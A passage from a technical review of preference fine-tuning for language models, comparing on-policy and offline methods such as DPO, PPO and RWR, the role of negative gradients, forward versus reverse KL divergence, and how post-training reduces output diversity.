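| On-policy RWR | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.5 h | 15.8 (9.3) | 15.5 h |
| On-policy DPO/IPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.4 h | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.4 h |

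Combining on-policy data with a negative gradient was best or tied for best on every task. On Min Length, the combination reached the same length as offline DPO in less than a third of the time, even though it had to generate its own training responses. On Skew Length, offline DPO converged sooner but to a worse solution. In the bandit, on-policy IPO and PPO reached the same reward, but IPO took 0.12 hours and PPO took 0.93.

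Many of the spreads are as large as the differences between methods. PPO's average length on Min Length is 20.5 with a spread of 25.4, and the Skew Length results for offline DPO, PPO and RWR are too close to rank. The solid findings on the length tasks are that on-policy DPO reliably reached the best solution and that offline DPO also did so on Min Length.

The table also complicates the case for on-policy sampling. Offline DPO had a better average than on-policy PPO on both length tasks, even though PPO samples from the current policy and has a negative gradient. Having these two features is evidently not enough, and the form of the loss also matters. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss gives a stronger and less noisy signal from the same batch. Another possible reason is that PPO sampled one response per prompt in these experiments, while on-policy DPO ranked several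 responses to each prompt.

Tajwar et al. did not test the combination of on-policy data and negative gradients on AlpacaFarm or UltraFeedback, and they caution that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO. Later online DPO experiments by Swamy et al. and Lanchantin et al. partly fill this gap, showing clear gains over offline DPO in models with 1.4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Later tests of learning from bad responses

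The most direct test of the negative gradient is to train on it alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 7,500 maths problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote eight solutions per problem. One version of the training used only the wrong solutions and made them less likely, while another used only the correct solutions and made them more likely.

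Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong solutions alone improved Pass@k over the untrained model at nearly every k up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that normalises rewards among responses to the same prompt. Training on correct solutions alone improved accuracy on single attempts, but for k above 8 the model did worse than before training, because it had become more confident in the solutions it already found and less likely to produce alternatives.

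The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering or answer directly. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the direct mode. After training on wrong solutions alone, it scored 94.0% on single attempts at the MATH test set, close to the 94.5% it had scored before this training when it reasoned at length. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training on correct solutions alone brought no improvement.

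The same mechanism that causes squeezing helps here. The wrong solutions come from the current policy, so an update often moves probability from a likely token to plausible alternatives, as pushing down A does in the table above. This can only work if the model already gives those alternatives some probability. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining existing knowledge, and both of their models were already strong at maths. Tajwar and colleagues expect the negative gradient to matter most when a model rarely produces good responses, but Zhu and colleagues' results don't show that pushing down bad responses would be enough in that case.

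Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), questioned whether the effect of a single update explains a whole training run. They took the finished model's answers to new prompts and checked, at earlier points in training, whether each half of the DPO gradient made those answers more likely. On prompts from a related dataset, the push towards preferred responses made them more likely early in training and the push away from dispreferred responses made them less likely, but later these roles reversed. On prompts like the training ones, the push towards preferred responses accounted for most of the increase, and the push away from dispreferred responses had no clear effect on the answers' probability.

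They then removed the downward push early in training, or the upward push later, when each seemed to be making the final answers worse. Either change lowered the win rates of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The early ablation is a cleaner test than comparing DPO with Pref-FT because it keeps DPO's weighting and removes only the downward push. The late one is harder to interpret because it leaves only a push away from bad responses, which can itself become unstable.

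Gradually shifting the emphasis from the upward to the downward push worked better than keeping them equal. Standard DPO gave Qwen3-1.7B a 72.1% win rate against its supervised starting model, while several gradual schedules gave between 83.6% and 87.9%. These win rates are not corrected for response length. Wang and colleagues saw the same reversal in a single run of online DPO, but in PPO and GRPO the downward push worked against the final answers throughout. The role of the negative gradient therefore depends on the loss and on whether the data are on-policy.

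The choice of bad responses also matters. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing maths solutions with wrong answers. They then ran DPO on target models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, using these solutions as the dispreferred responses and the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks.

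| Model | After RL | DPO, ordinary wrong answers | DPO, plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

These averages are too low because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight, but the error affects every row equally and doesn't change the ranking. On all three models, DPO with plausible wrong answers scored higher than DPO with ordinary ones, which scored lower than no DPO. The average gains over reinforcement learning alone are small, about half a point or less, and uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter model, scores rose from 11.0 to 14.7 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 39.9 to 36.4 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

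The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that DPO raises the probability of the preferred response more easily when the two responses are very different, because the two studies measured different things. Very different responses make it easy to raise the probability of one and lower that of the other, but the model may learn only to avoid obvious mistakes. Di and colleagues argue that a rejected response that is almost correct forces the model to learn what makes it wrong.

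## The mode-seeking theory and its limits

Tajwar and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling and the negative gradient both help because they make training *mode-seeking*, meaning that the policy quickly concentrates its probability on a few good responses. Supervised training on fixed data is instead *mode-covering*, meaning that it raises the probability of all the good responses at once, and so raises each of them slowly.

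### Two directions of KL divergence

Let q be the target distribution over responses and p the policy. The KL divergence between them depends on which one does the averaging:

forward KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p)

reverse KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Forward KL is large when the policy gives little probability to responses that are common under the target, whereas reverse KL is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under the target. Suppose the target gives two good responses 50% each, and the policy gives them 99% and 1%. Forward KL is then 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. As the policy's probability for the second response shrinks towards zero, forward KL grows without limit but reverse KL rises only to about 0.69, so a policy can leave out half of the good responses and still have a low reverse KL.

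Textbooks usually make this point about models that are too simple to match the target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks spreads over both under forward KL and settles on one under reverse KL. This may not apply to a language model, which is more flexible. Tajwar et al. claim that the two divergences behave differently during training even when the policy could match the target exactly.

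### Which methods minimise which divergence

Three lemmas connect the training methods to this distinction. Lemma 6.1 concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The best policy π* for that objective is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a constant Z, so the reward can be written as

r = β log Z + β log(π*/π_ref)

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

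average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so maximising the left side is the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*. The identity is not new. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) repeats it and refers readers to a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues for details.

The lemma also covers on-policy versions of supervised methods, such as online RWR, but Tajwar et al. assert without argument that these minimise the same loss. That is only partly right. On a fresh batch, the first gradient step of RWR matches, on average, a reinforcement learning step with reward exp(r/β) instead of r and no KL penalty. Later steps on the same batch pull the policy towards a reweighted copy of the older policy that generated the batch.

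Lemma 6.2 concerns contrastive methods. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, η for the learning rate and c₂ for the weight on the push-down term. To first order, this term changes the margin between the two log-probabilities by an extra

η c₂ (‖g_l‖² − g_l · g_w)

According to the lemma, some choice of dispreferred responses always makes this extra change zero or positive. Tajwar and colleagues prove this by averaging over dispreferred responses drawn from the current policy. The average of g_l is then zero because probabilities sum to one, so the second term vanishes and only the squared length remains. A squared length can't be negative, so at least one response must make the change zero or positive.

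This is a weak guarantee for offline DPO, whose dispreferred responses come from a fixed dataset and may not be suitable. A wider margin also isn't enough to establish mode-seeking. The paper's argument for mode-seeking relies on the claim that probability taken from dispreferred responses goes mostly to responses that are already likely. Ren and Sutherland later analysed this as the squeezing effect. Under the lemma, the push-down term also makes the preferred response more likely when the two gradients don't point in similar directions on average. But Pref-FT makes both responses more likely while training on only one, which suggests that the gradients often do in practice.

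Lemma 6.3 concerns offline supervised methods, which draw responses from the reference policy and give each a weight F. Their loss equals, up to constants, the forward KL from a target proportional to π_ref · F. For RWR, F is exp(r/β), so this target is the optimal policy π* if both use the same β. Other methods can have very different targets. For example, when both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, Pref-FT's target can at most double a response's probability, however good the response is. A supervised method may therefore fall short because of a poor target rather than because it minimises forward KL.

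### One gradient step

To compare the divergences directly, Tajwar and colleagues give them the same target q. They also simplify the policy to a list of responses, each with its own independent logit. One step of gradient descent then changes the logits as follows:

forward KL: η (q − p)

reverse KL: η p [log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q)]

Forward KL moves each logit by the difference between the response's target and current probabilities. Reverse KL uses the logarithm of their ratio, which can be very large, but multiplies it by the current probability. Under reverse KL, the logit of a response with almost no probability therefore hardly moves, even if its target probability is one half.

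The paper gives no numerical examples, so the calculations from here on only illustrate its formulas. Suppose A is a bad response, B and C are good ones, and the learning rate is 1.

| Response | Start | Target | Logit change, forward | Logit change, reverse | After one step, forward | After one step, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | −0.88 | −0.51 | 71.3% | 78.1% |
| B | 9% | 49% | +0.40 | +0.44 | 25.6% | 20.4% |
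| C | 1% | 49% | +0.48 | +0.07 | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Reverse KL strongly favours B, the likelier of the two good responses, while forward KL raises C's logit slightly more than B's. So reverse KL is mode-seeking here, as the theory predicts. But it isn't faster, since after one step B and C together hold 22% under reverse KL and 29% under forward KL.

Reverse KL overtakes forward KL if training continues. After two steps, the good responses together have 51% of the probability under forward KL and 55% under reverse KL. After three steps, they have 65% and 84%. Reverse KL speeds up once B's probability is high enough that it no longer keeps the update small. By the third step under reverse KL, B has 82%, far above its target of 49%, and C still has only 2%.

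### When reverse KL moves probability faster

Theorem 6.5 compares the two divergences over a single step. It takes two responses, x₁ and x₂, and asks how much the log-probability of x₁ rises relative to that of x₂. It has three cases, each of which holds for suitable constants:

- **Equal current probabilities, different targets.** If x₁ has the higher target, reverse KL separates the two responses more than forward KL does.
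- **Equal targets well above the current probabilities.** If x₁ is currently likelier, reverse KL favours it more than forward KL does. B and C in the table are an example.
- **Equal targets far below the current probabilities.** If x₁ is currently likelier, reverse KL lowers it relative to x₂ more than forward KL does.

When two responses have equal current probabilities, the constants determine whether reverse or forward KL separates them more. If both responses have probability 0.4 and their targets are 0.30 and 0.01, reverse KL opens a gap of 1.36 between their log-probabilities and forward KL opens a gap of 0.29. If both have probability 0.05 and their targets are 0.6 and 0.2, the gap is 0.05 under reverse KL and 0.40 under forward KL.

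Reverse KL separates the two responses more than forward KL exactly when their current probability p exceeds (q₁ − q₂)/log(q₁/q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the targets. This threshold always lies between the two targets, and is 0.085 in the first example and 0.36 in the second. If both responses are below their targets, as good responses usually are early in training, p is below the threshold and forward KL separates them more.

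The case with low targets has a similar restriction. Suppose two bad responses have probabilities of 89% and 10%, the only good response has 1%, and the targets are 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%. Forward KL lowers the more likely bad response relative to the other by 0.79, and reverse KL by only 0.47, which is the opposite of what the theorem describes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the targets to be low enough, but with these starting probabilities the bad responses' targets would have to be below about 10⁻²⁰.

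### Good responses that start out rare

The theorem helps least where the experiments showed the largest benefits, which was when good responses were unlikely under the reference policy. Under R1 in the bandit problem, the ideal response is billions of times less likely than the most likely one. If each complete response had its own logit, a reverse KL step would hardly change the ideal response's logit, while a forward KL step would raise it by nearly the response's whole target probability. The case with high equal targets still applies, but it predicts only which good response gains more, not whether good responses gain quickly overall.

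Other differences between the theory and the experiments are more likely to explain the results. A forward KL step towards q requires samples from q, which no offline method has, and under R1 the target of best-of-N is far from the optimal policy. Real policies also don't have independent logits, and the bandit policy can improve one token at a time. Once good responses are fairly common, reverse KL can speed up, as in the three-step example.

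*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper with the same first author, tested the problem of rare successes more directly. It considers tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. Let s be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of s, while maximum likelihood follows the gradient of log s, which is the same gradient divided by s. A prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time therefore counts 100 times as much under maximum likelihood as under reinforcement learning.

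In one experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where they could compute the exact likelihood. Supervised training improved steadily from a low starting accuracy, but REINFORCE made no real progress, even with very many samples per image. Their method, MaxRL, also samples from the current policy, but divides the update by the number of successful samples instead of the total number. With enough samples, it closely matched supervised training.

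This result supports on-policy sampling but not the mode-seeking explanation for it. MaxRL is fully on-policy, and it learns better from rare successes than standard reinforcement learning does because it comes closer to maximum likelihood. The comparison isn't exact, because MaxRL changes how much each prompt counts, not which of several correct answers to the same prompt gains most.

### The objection from the optimum

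GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, question whether the direction of the KL divergence causes policies to concentrate. They show that the optimal policy, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), is often concentrated. In those cases, even a perfect optimiser would lose diversity.

One reason is that small differences in reward become large differences in probability. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds against another by about 22,000. Another reason applies even when rewards are equal. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for both responses and cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. If B and C have equal rewards and start at 9% and 1%, B remains nine times as likely as C under the optimal policy, at any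 value of β.

So in the worked example, B and C can both have targets of 49% only if C's reward is higher than B's by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. The theorem's case with high equal targets also requires unequal rewards when training starts from the reference policy, because the two responses have different starting probabilities but the same target.

If B and C have equal rewards and the target for A is still 2%, the targets for B and C are 88.2% and 9.8%. One forward KL step then raises B's log-probability relative to C's by 0.70, while one reverse KL step raises it by 0.44. So when two responses are equally good, forward KL at first favours the likelier one more than reverse KL does.

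The theorem is about the intermediate steps of training, not the optimum. Tajwar and colleagues state that both divergences should reach the same target in their simple setting, but they study the steps before that because developers usually stop training early to avoid overfitting. The two analyses are therefore compatible. But a concentrated policy at the end of training is not evidence of mode-seeking, since the objective's optimum may itself be concentrated.

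The objection also suggests changing the rewards rather than the KL penalty. Switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL doesn't turn reinforcement learning into forward KL training, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the resulting target can be just as concentrated. Their method, MARA, raises the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference policy until the optimal policy gives all good responses the same probability. For C, the increase would be β ln 9. In their experiments on language models and on models that generate molecules, this improved diversity without lowering quality.

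### The cost in diversity

Concentrating on a few good responses does no harm if a user needs only one good answer, but it is a drawback when a task calls for many different ones or when a developer plans to sample repeatedly and keep the best.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this happens during training without a KL penalty. They also use independent logits. In their analysis, the log-ratio of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

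p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, as in the reverse KL formula. If B and C both earn 1 and A earns 0, the starting probabilities of 9% and 1% make B pull away from C at a rate of 0.9 × 0.08, or 0.072, although the two are equally good. The drift speeds up as B becomes likelier, to more than 0.2 by the time B and C together hold about half of the probability. It then slows, because a shrinks towards zero, but it never reverses.

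Sinha and colleagues removed the multiplier by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears among the samples for the same prompt. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers the trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
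| Boolean/DNA interaction | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both versions had a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, so the penalty alone did not preserve diversity.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL itself. They add a term to GRPO that pulls the policy's relative probabilities for a group of samples towards a distribution that favours higher rewards but still gives every sample some probability. On a set of hard optimisation problems, this raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. They present the term as an approximation to forward KL, but it is a squared error on samples from the current policy, so the gain doesn't show that the direction of the divergence was the cause.

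Models can also lose diversity in ways other than mode-seeking. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct models from a broader mix of sources. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

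| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL to its training data, caused the largest drop in diversity in both. A mode-covering loss evidently doesn't protect diversity when the data are narrow. DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little diversity left. The stages aren't fully independent, since the Instruct models started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning.

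Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity but improved less. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they answered 49% to 61% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Some of the diversity that the other models lost was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that the share of the loss that remained when they counted only correct outputs ranged from 38% on a set of programming problems to 83% on a test of following instructions.
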